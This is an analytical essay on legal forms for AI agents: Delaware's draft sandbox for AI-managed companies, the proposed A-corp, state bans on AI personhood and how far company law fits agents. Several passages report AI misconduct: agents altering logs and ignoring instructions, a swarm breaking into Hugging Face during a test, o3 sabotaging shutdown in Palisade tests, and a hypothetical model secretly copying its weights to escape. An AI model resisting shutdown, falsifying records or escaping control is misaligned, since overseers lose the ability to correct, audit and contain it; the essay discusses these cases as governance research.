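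Another clause could make the liability shield much weaker than intended. It requires the owner to add money as needed to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce this duty. Suppose an AIC with $1 million loses a lawsuit for $50 million. On a literal reading, the AIC is now undercapitalised and the owner must make up the difference, so the shield fails in the kind of case it is meant for. A court might avoid this result by relying on the clause that protects owners from liability "by way of contribution". Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, notes that Ann Lipton, a law professor, has also questioned whether an AIC would give owners the protection they want.

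An owner could limit their own losses by holding the AIC through an LLC with little money. The LLC would have to prove that it was adequately capitalised when it applied, but the draft does not expressly require it to remain so. The draft also does not expressly require the LLC to name its human owners, though the committee could ask for their names.

Officials could close an AIC far more quickly than Ohio could pursue Standard Oil. The Secretary of State could suspend or dissolve it at once on reasonable grounds to believe that its owner had broken the law or was about to, or had done something "harmful to the interests of this State or its residents". The owner could appeal to the committee but could not seek judicial review of its decision. But some creditors would have three years from the notice of dissolution to bring claims. The act would expire before then, and the draft has no rule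 for claims still open when it does.

### The case for AICs, and the money

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business whether or not the law is ready. They expect the activity to move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach if American states offer agents no legal form. A company, by contrast, has a name, assets and a registered address, so a victim knows whom to sue. They also point out that the trial would give legislators evidence before deciding on a permanent law.

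Callahan made a similar argument at a committee meeting in June, according to Spotlight Delaware. He said that Morgan Stanley already lets AI agents use its stock-trading platforms, and that no one is clearly accountable when agents' transactions go wrong. This overstates the gap in the law. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Delaware's draft would come close to making the airline's argument law within the sandbox. The accountability argument is stronger for agents whose owners nobody can identify, but those owners are the least likely to apply to a committee.

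Delaware also has a financial interest, since company taxes and fees bring in about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission in June that a new type of entity would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". The previous April, the investor Mark Cuban had urged some state to let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency that usually tracks the dollar. He wrote that the "first to market makes a killing", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the state's sandbox plans. According to Fasken, Texas and Nevada have been drawing companies away from Delaware for the past four years.

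The sandbox would earn Delaware almost nothing. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so the state would need more than 20,000 of them to add 1 per cent to what its Division of Corporations collects. AICs would raise substantial revenue only if they became an ordinary option open to everyone. Patibanda-Sanchez has said she wants to move them into the state's permanent law if the tests go well. American states took decades to get from special charters to general incorporation. Delaware could make a similar change for AICs in about three years, and the potential revenue gives it a motive to do so.

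### Objections, and a letter from Congress

Several law professors doubt that anyone needs the new entity. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called it "a solution in search of a problem", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, and worried that owners would outsource their liability. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia said Delaware had no overall plan for dealing with harm. Andrew Baker of the University of California thought the most likely result was an overly generous liability shield. State Representative Frank Burns expects the shield to encourage riskier AI models.

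Their objections are easier to answer for a trial than for a permanent law. A committee that admitted a dozen well-funded companies and refused the nuclear plant would limit the harm however the shield was worded. The objections would be stronger if Delaware later dropped the committee but kept the shield.

Fasken's review raises a more basic objection. Human managers are restrained not only by damages but also by the risk of losing their job or reputation or going to prison, and perhaps by conscience. None of these restrains an AI manager, at least not in any way that anyone knows how to rely on. The owner's exposure to liability therefore matters more, but the shield reduces it.

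The safeguards also depend on the agent keeping honest records. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Recent reports describe other agents that ignored instructions or altered logs. Callahan answered that these incidents involved technical sandboxes, the sealed computing environments meant to contain software, while Delaware's sandbox is a legal one. "The difference is like a firewall and a fire code", he told WHYY, and he said a fire is no reason to scrap the code. The two kinds of sandbox do differ, but the legal one relies on technical controls, because an owner must swear that he can stop the agent and officials would judge the agent partly by its own logs.

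On 26 October James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). He was concerned that AICs could shield powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts, and that hidden interests could shape the rules to keep out competitors. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency* reports that he asked for documents going back to January 2025, including officials' AI chat logs, by 9 November.

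Much of the suspicion concerns Norm Ai. Nay's article with Patibanda-Sanchez described a public-private partnership "led by Norm Ai", and the Department of State declined to answer WHYY's questions about it. Delaware Public Media found that the state had paid the company $10,000 for consulting in September. The sum is small, but a firm that sells legal compliance for AI agents could gain far more from helping to write the rules those agents must follow. Companies have been close to the drafting of company law before, as when James Dill shaped New Jersey's 1896 act, but Norm Ai's interest in the rules is still a good reason to publish the agreement.

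Meyer dismissed the letter, which came days before an election, as politics. Democrats then won the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Comer will lose his chairmanship in January. Burns, a Democrat, said concern about AI was not partisan and warned that a federal takeover of company law could end Delaware's business. Congress repeatedly failed to agree on such a takeover between 1899 and 1914, but Delaware would have more to lose now.

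At the end of November 2026 nobody had introduced the bill. The full AI Commission still had questions about the draft, so the draft had not gone to the governor or the legislature, which returns in January 2027. Because the draft imposes a tax, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house.

### The A-corp

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, start from the problem of telling which AI did what, which Delaware's committee would face only one company at a time. They imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up his home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to look for better connections. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and no company recognises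 the agent that approved the connection.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law needs. Thin identity connects each of an AI agent's actions to a responsible human. Thick identity distinguishes one agent from another, which matters because agents increasingly make decisions that no human reviews. A penalty can deter an agent directly only if its target lasts and has consistent goals, and a swarm of temporary copies may meet neither condition.

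One proposal is the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a registered legal person that AI systems run and identifiable humans must own. Each A-corp has its own secure digital certificate, and an action counts as the company's only if it carries that certificate. The owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass narrower permissions to other agents, such as permission to spend a small amount with one supplier. Like the common seal that the Sheepscott proprietors got in 1793, the certificate lets outsiders know when a corporate body has agreed to something.

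This connects contracts and payments to an owner fairly directly, but it works less well for the break-in in their own example. A supplier can refuse an order that has no certificate, but an agent can log in to a neighbour's router without showing one. The owner could also be a nominee, as can happen on any company register.

The argument about thick identity is more ambitious. Agents need money and computing power whatever their goals, and A-corps would hold both. An AI manager that gave broad permissions to an agent with different goals could lose those assets, so it would have reason to check its subordinates carefully. A-corps that chose subordinates badly would run out of money and disappear. Over time, Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with stable goals, which would take precautions to avoid paying damages.

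This theory has not yet been tested by experiment. Bankruptcy removes companies that waste money, but a company that profits by harming outsiders can last a long time. Damages deter an A-corp only up to the value of its assets. The pressure to organise well also depends on A-corps being the main way for agents to get resources, because an agent that could rent computing power without one would have less to lose.

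Perhaps for that reason, Arbel and colleagues do not think voluntary adoption would be enough. They propose a public registry and, eventually, legal mandates. Britain did something similar in 1844, when it made large partnerships register because the fraudulent ones would never have volunteered. The A-corp follows general incorporation in other ways too. A human owner registers a standard form of company, and the law relies mainly on identification and liability afterwards. Delaware's committee would consider whether a particular use of AI should go ahead, while the A-corp is meant for an economy with millions of agents, where no committee could review each one.

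Kevin Werbach, who teaches legal studies at the Wharton School, has suggested tiered registration, in which an agent's obligations depend on its tier. Under such a scheme, an agent that books restaurant tables might face much lighter rules than one that manages investments. Tiers would avoid both a full review of every agent and a single rule for all of them, but somebody would still have to decide which tier each agent belonged in.

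### States that refuse AI personhood

Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred its courts and agencies from recognising personhood in AI, bodies of water, plants, the weather and astronomical objects. These lists suggest that legislators had campaigns for the rights of rivers and lakes in mind at least as much as software. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 is more clearly about AI, and would also stop AI systems from owning property or serving as company managers.

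The main argument for laws against AI legal personhood is that they keep responsibility with humans. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that people could use AI legal persons to avoid their own obligations, and that victims would have little recourse against a defendant with no money and no fear of punishment. That year the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots. In 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, law and other fields signed an open letter against the idea, partly because they thought it would let manufacturers escape liability. The Commission did not adopt the proposal. A ban also stops AI systems from building up wealth in their own names, which would be hard to undo if the systems turned out to be dangerous.

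Opponents reply that denying personhood does not stop agents from acting, and may leave a victim with nobody to sue if the human behind an agent is untraceable or bankrupt. Goldstein and Salib have argued elsewhere that an AI system able to own property and enforce contracts would have something to gain from cooperating with humans and something to lose from conflict. That argument depends on AI systems having lasting goals of their own, so it is weaker for today's short-lived agents. A moral objection is that a legislature that rules out personhood in advance settles a question about AI systems' interests that philosophers have not resolved.

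These laws would probably not keep a Delaware AIC out, because they deny personhood to the AI, and the legal person in Delaware's scheme is the company. The draft does treat an AI agent as a "person" when it refers to the manager, and a Utah judge might refuse to accept that. But under the internal affairs doctrine, courts in other states would normally apply Delaware's rules on who manages a Delaware company. A state could instead refuse to let AICs register as out-of-state companies, though that would cover only business within its borders.

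## Where does the comparison between companies and AI agents hold, and where does it fail?

Delaware's draft and the A-corp are both based on the assumption that AI agents are enough like companies for company law to handle them. The comparison holds best when an agent needs something that only other people or the law can provide, such as a bank account or an enforceable contract. It is weaker when an agent can do harm without those things, or when nobody can tell which agent acted. The history of companies also offers little guidance on the combined effect of millions of agents that each obey the law.

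### What the state can withhold

A company cannot exist without a legal act, but anyone with a copy of a model and a computer can start an agent, and that agent can start others. A government therefore cannot block the creation of agents the way a legislature could once block a corporation by refusing it a charter.

This difference is smaller than it looks, because refusing a charter did not usually stop a business either, as the Essex Bank showed. An agent without a legal entity is in a similar position to an unincorporated firm. It can act, but it cannot own what it earns or sue anyone who breaks a promise to it.

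Arbel and colleagues build on this with their resource constraint thesis. They define an agent as something that acts to bring about goals, and argue that any goal takes resources. An agent that runs a vending machine needs stock. Some resources are permissions, such as a licence to operate heavy machinery or the right to use a trademark. Computing power matters most, because an agent cannot run without it, and with more of it an agent can run more copies and reason for longer. If A-corps hold these resources, a court that takes an A-corp's assets makes it harder for the agents inside to reach their goals. This can influence the agents even if they don't fear it or care about their own survival, as long as they recognise that they will fail without resources. AI safety researchers usually treat an agent's drive to acquire resources as a danger, but here it gives the law a way to influence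 the agent.

Their best example is a model that secretly copies its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, to a hidden web address. They compare the copy to DNA in a test tube because it does nothing until someone runs it. It would also be "unbanked". A firm that sold the copy computing power could not sue it for an unpaid bill the way it could sue an A-corp.

That would not deter a seller who takes payment in advance. Many agents also never need to buy computing power, because their owners provide it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 already had computing power because they were taking part in a test. Small models run on ordinary computers, and Arbel and colleagues point to a version of a publicly released OpenAI model with most of its guardrails removed. Anyone who downloads it can run it without going through a seller. The thesis works best for an agent that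 has escaped its owner and is trying to grow, and worst for one whose owner wants it to do harm.

The thesis also depends on sellers and banks turning away agents that have no A-corp, and Arbel and colleagues accept that many would not do so voluntarily. Buyers and sellers of illegal goods both prefer anonymity, as on Silk Road, the online drug market. An honest business may also avoid checking, because checks cost money and lose customers. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents that take economically significant actions to carry A-corp credentials, and to require businesses to verify them or risk sharing liability for the harm. As with a payment card, a business could confirm that the credentials are valid, and investigators could trace the holder later. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and driving.

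Control over AI agents through computing power would be harder to maintain than control over new banks. New American banks had to accept federal review because they could not get deposit insurance anywhere else, but computing power has many sellers in many countries. The most capable models need large data centres, which relatively few companies own, so a government could require those companies to check their customers. It would have much less control over smaller models. One careless seller could be enough for someone to avoid the checks, just as a fraudster who wants a shell company needs only one careless provider.

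### Who there is to punish

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, objects to making AI systems legal persons at all. His draft book chapter *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that companies are groups of humans, so their decisions ultimately lead back to people, whereas an AI system is something humans made, and even its makers may not understand why it acts as it does. If a self-driving car were its own legal person, the manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to collect damages from the car, which owns nothing. Chesterman also thinks that trade does not require AI personhood. Under American laws on electronic transactions, a contract made by software binds the person who used it, just as a slip of the pen binds the writer.

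The law recognises some legal persons that are not groups of humans, and Chesterman mentions temples in India and a river in New Zealand. But a river does not sign contracts or hire staff, and human guardians speak for it. An AI system that did business in its own name would be a new kind of legal person.

Employees can restrain a company that wants to break the law, because it needs people willing to do it, and any of them can refuse, resign or tell the police. The law can also punish them separately from the company. Arbel and colleagues use the example of a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. A court might make Wal-Mart pay if a manager encouraged the killing or could easily have prevented it, but nobody would want the law to stop there, because the employee could have chosen not to kill. Arbel and colleagues argue that punishing only the humans behind AI agents would be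 like always suing Wal-Mart and never arresting the killer. They want penalties that reach the agents, by taking the resources of the A-corp that the agents run.

Such penalties will work only if agents have lasting goals that losing money would hinder. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs, as a sign that models pursue goals nobody gave them. Hadfield and Koh (2025) are more cautious in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey written for economists. They report experiments in which language models chose as consistently as the rational agents in textbooks, and others that cast doubt on whether models have stable preferences. In a 2024 test of economic reasoning in strategic situations, the best model did only 33 per cent better than guessing. Current models reason far better, but this does not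 show that their preferences are stable over time.

Making the owner responsible for everything an AI agent does is also harder than Chesterman's comparison to a pen suggests. Hadfield and Koh point out that the law seldom holds people liable for harm they could not foresee or prevent, and that even strict liability for defective products has exceptions. An employer or other principal is normally liable only for acts within an agent's authority. If the owner told the AI agent only to "go make $1 million", it is hard to say what the agent had authority to do.

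Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, argues that as agents grow more independent, the owner's responsibility becomes a formality, because the person who pays made none of the decisions. He adds the cases of an "escaped" AI, which its owner no longer controls, and an "orphan" AI, whose owner has disappeared. He proposes that AI systems run narrow-purpose companies under a holding company that humans control, and says a pilot using European limited companies is in development.

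But the law already makes people pay for decisions they did not take. An employer pays for a delivery driver's accident, which encourages him to choose careful drivers and buy insurance. The owner of an agent would have the same reasons to choose a reliable model. Brensing's escaped and orphan agents are problems for this approach, but an owner who sets up a supervised holding company is not the most likely to abandon an agent.

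Chesterman would allow companies for AI systems if any limit on liability were open and followed the usual rules. The A-corp must have identifiable human owners, so it avoids the most serious part of his objection. The main remaining dispute is about limited liability. Arbel and colleagues favour it as a starting point, partly to encourage people to use A-corps, though they say courts should be quick to hold the owners liable and that the rule could change if it works badly. Chesterman's position is stronger as long as nobody knows whether fines deter agents. The pedestrian in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* could sue the driver as well as Carlton's taxi company, which had few assets, but someone harmed by an A-corp with little money would have no driver to sue.

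In one respect, liability would be stricter for an A-corp than for an ordinary company. An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted for private reasons. In 1995, for example, California's highest court held that a hospital did not have to pay for an employee's sexual assault on a patient. An A-corp could not use this defence, or claim that an agent had exceeded its powers, because its agents would have no legal existence apart from it.

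### Which agent is which

A company keeps its register number even if all its directors and shareholders change, but an AI agent has no such number, and it may not be clear where one agent ends and another begins. One agent can split into copies that each do part of a job, and models from different developers can work on the same task. Over time, an owner can replace an agent's model, instructions and memory until nothing of the original remains. OpenAI says its researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often in concurrent sessions. A researcher with four sessions open might be using one agent or four, depending on the purpose of the count.

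Hadfield and Koh reply that governments have always constructed legal identity. They trace it to the fourth century BCE, when Qin rulers in China imposed surnames on their subjects to tax and conscript them. In Athens a man had to be a registered citizen to own land or enforce a contract in court. Firms today must register before they can sue. Nobody has built the equivalent for AI agents, and Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to do it. Every agent that makes contracts could have a registered human or company that is responsible for all its actions, or agents could become legal persons with assets that a court could seize. They also ask how long a register should keep an agent's record. A permanent blacklist would punish an agent forever for an accident, but an agent that could erase its record would have little reason to behave.

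A register number is enough to find a responsible human but may not deter the agent itself. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. If the twins are devoted to each other and happy when either succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and transfer her own property to Betty before a court can take it. To deter them, the law has to treat the indifferent twins as two people and the devoted twins as one.

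Copies of a model could be like either pair. In the Palisade tests, researchers told some models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again if it shut down. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more after this warning. Arbel and colleagues take this to mean that some models may care about their copies, but the warning could also just have made the shutdown sound more serious.

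A register number identifies the legal person that signed a contract but not who made the decision. Company law faced this problem with the Standard Oil trustees and Carlton's taxi companies. AI agents make it much worse, because starting another copy of a model is far easier than forming another company.

The A-corp tries to avoid the problem by not counting agents. A public registry would record what each digital key allowed its holder to do, such as buying one kind of asset, spending up to $10,000 or acting until a certain date. A supplier's computer could check these limits in a fraction of a second, and an order outside them would fail. The supplier would not need to know whether the same agent ordered the goods and paid for them.

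A register would also miss a problem that ordinary companies seldom caused. Companies with different owners usually have different managers, but they can use the same AI model. Hadfield and Koh warn that these companies would then tend to make mistakes together, instead of their mistakes cancelling out. Their example is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped about $1 trillion off share values in fifteen minutes.

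They also report experiments in which separate pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence of this at German petrol stations after 2017. The Standard Oil trust needed a signed agreement, which Ohio's attorney general eventually found printed in a book. If programs learn to avoid price wars by themselves, there may be no agreement to find, and the companies will appear unconnected in the register.

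### Whether the entities would multiply

If agents must act through companies, an owner could try to avoid responsibility by forming a separate company for each agent. Arbel and colleagues think this is unlikely because every new A-corp would cost money to register and fund, and splitting a business into thousands of pieces would make it harder to run. They note that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But they also describe people hiding behind "subsidiaries of subsidiaries", and they expect "a great many A-corps" to help keep dangerous ones in check.

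AT&T is a fair example of an operating business with one brand and a reputation to protect. People form many companies when each one protects or hides something. Carlton had a company for every two cabs, Lehman Brothers had thousands, and so did five people Global Witness found on the British register. A modest fee would probably not stop this, since incorporations in Britain did not fall when the fee doubled in 2026.

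At Delaware's prices, a thousand LLCs would cost roughly $400,000 in the first year, including the annual tax. This would put off a small-time fraudster, but a business protecting its other assets from a $50 million claim might think it cheap. The price could also be much lower. Brensing reports that two other writers propose having one main LLC look after an AI model, with a separate "series" for each use of the model. Each series would have its own assets and debts. Delaware already lets an LLC create protected series without a new filing for each, so the register need not show how many exist.

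A minimum capital requirement would do more than a fee to discourage owners from forming many A-corps, because they would have to lock up money in each one. But German founders avoided their country's minimum by registering companies in Britain, so a minimum for A-corps would have to apply wherever their agents did business, regardless of where the A-corps were registered. A fee that rose with the number of A-corps under one owner, as Florida's did for chain stores, would discourage owners from forming more of them more directly, but only if officials knew who the owners were.

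Chesterman warns that the more artificial persons the law creates, the more legal personhood risks becoming a mere administrative label. His warning would be justified if one owner could register a thousand A-corps to contain a separate risk in each.

### Thirty thousand files

Whether officials can review registrations also depends on what has to be registered. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents at once, about the number that Anthropic reported in September 2026 for one internal platform. If each agent has its own file and a careful official can read a file in an hour, reading them all would take one person 30,000 hours, or 15 working years of about 2,000 hours each. If all ten voting members of Delaware's committee had to read every file, they would spend 150 working years on one company.

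The officials could divide the files among themselves, but it would be difficult. Delaware's committee would normally have 30 days to decide, or about 170 working hours, so the state would need nearly 180 full-time readers for one person to read each file in time. Many agents would have finished their work before anyone reached their files. If the company replaced all its agents every day, 3,750 people would have to read for eight hours a day to keep up.

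If the company submitted one filing for the whole platform, an official could read it in an hour, or about an eighth of a second per agent. The company could state who is responsible, what the agents are for and how it would stop them, but the official could not learn from the filing what a particular agent had done.

Delaware's draft uses a unit between these two, because an applicant must file separately for each use of AI. If the 30,000 agents did 200 different jobs, there would be 200 filings, which one official could read in five weeks. Pennsylvania's legislature passed about 200 company bills in 1855.

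One filing per company would be manageable even for a whole country. FinCEN once expected 32.6 million American companies to report their owners. If one in a hundred of them used AI agents and filed once, there would be 326,000 filings, which 163 officials could read in a year at 2,000 each. If those companies ran 100 agents each and had to file for every agent, reading the filings would take 16,300 officials.

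The older laws also applied to a unit that somebody could review. Pennsylvania's Assembly approved one turnpike company and did not have to approve every wagon that would use its road. Reviewing each AI agent would be more like inspecting every wagon before it left Philadelphia.

Software could read all 30,000 files, but someone would have to decide whether to trust the software. The agents' developers already struggle to check what the agents produce. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and code should be easier to check than most of what agents do, because a reviewer can run it.

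### Many lawful companies at once

Companies can also harm people's livelihoods without any one of them breaking a rule, and the old limits mostly did not address this. A capital ceiling limited the size of each company but not the number of companies. The Sherman Act covered monopolies and agreements between rivals, so it did not protect a hand weaver who lost his trade to dozens of mills that each obeyed the law.

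Chain-store taxes came closer to controlling total numbers, but Florida's fee depended on how many shops one owner had, so a hundred owners opening one shop each would all have paid the lowest rate. After 1935, federal officials could consider the total number of banks in a town, though mainly to keep banks from failing.

The clearest example comes from outside company law. In the 1930s New York had more taxis than its passengers could support, and drivers' earnings fell. In 1937 the city capped the number of taxi licences. The cap was still in force when Carlton was running his ten corporations. Forming an eleventh would not have given him another cab, because the cap applied to cabs regardless of how many companies an owner had.

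The cap also shows how such a limit can go wrong. By the early 2010s some licences sold for more than $1 million, so much of the benefit went to their owners and not to drivers. Then ride-hailing apps added tens of thousands of cars that the cap did not cover, and the price of a licence collapsed. The city did not limit the number of those cars until 2018.

History makes a limit on the total number of AI agents harder to justify in one way, because the spread of companies was mostly good for employment. But a new mill had to hire people, even if it ruined hand weavers, whereas a company run by agents might hire hardly anyone.

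Companies also had natural limits on their growth. Hadfield and Koh explain that economists attribute these limits mostly to people, who are slow to pass on what they know and need supervision and incentives to work. Agents can share information almost instantly, and their developers can try to train them not to shirk. In one model Hadfield and Koh describe, falling coordination costs cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries.

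They also describe a more extreme model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some machines tend to copy themselves faster than others, and market participants cannot reliably tell them apart. Over time the fast copiers take over, until all economic activity consists of machines making machines and people have nothing left to consume. The model leaves out a great deal, including any government that might step in, so it is not a forecast. But it describes a harm that officials could miss if they examined one company at a time, since no single trade looks like the cause.

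Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could tax A-corps and share the money, either with people who lose their jobs or with everyone. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record. Taxes might even reduce the work of AI agents less than that of humans, who can choose leisure instead. All of this is possible, and a register would help governments find the A-corps they want to tax. But a state that came to depend on taxes from A-corps, as Delaware depends on company fees, would be reluctant to limit their number.
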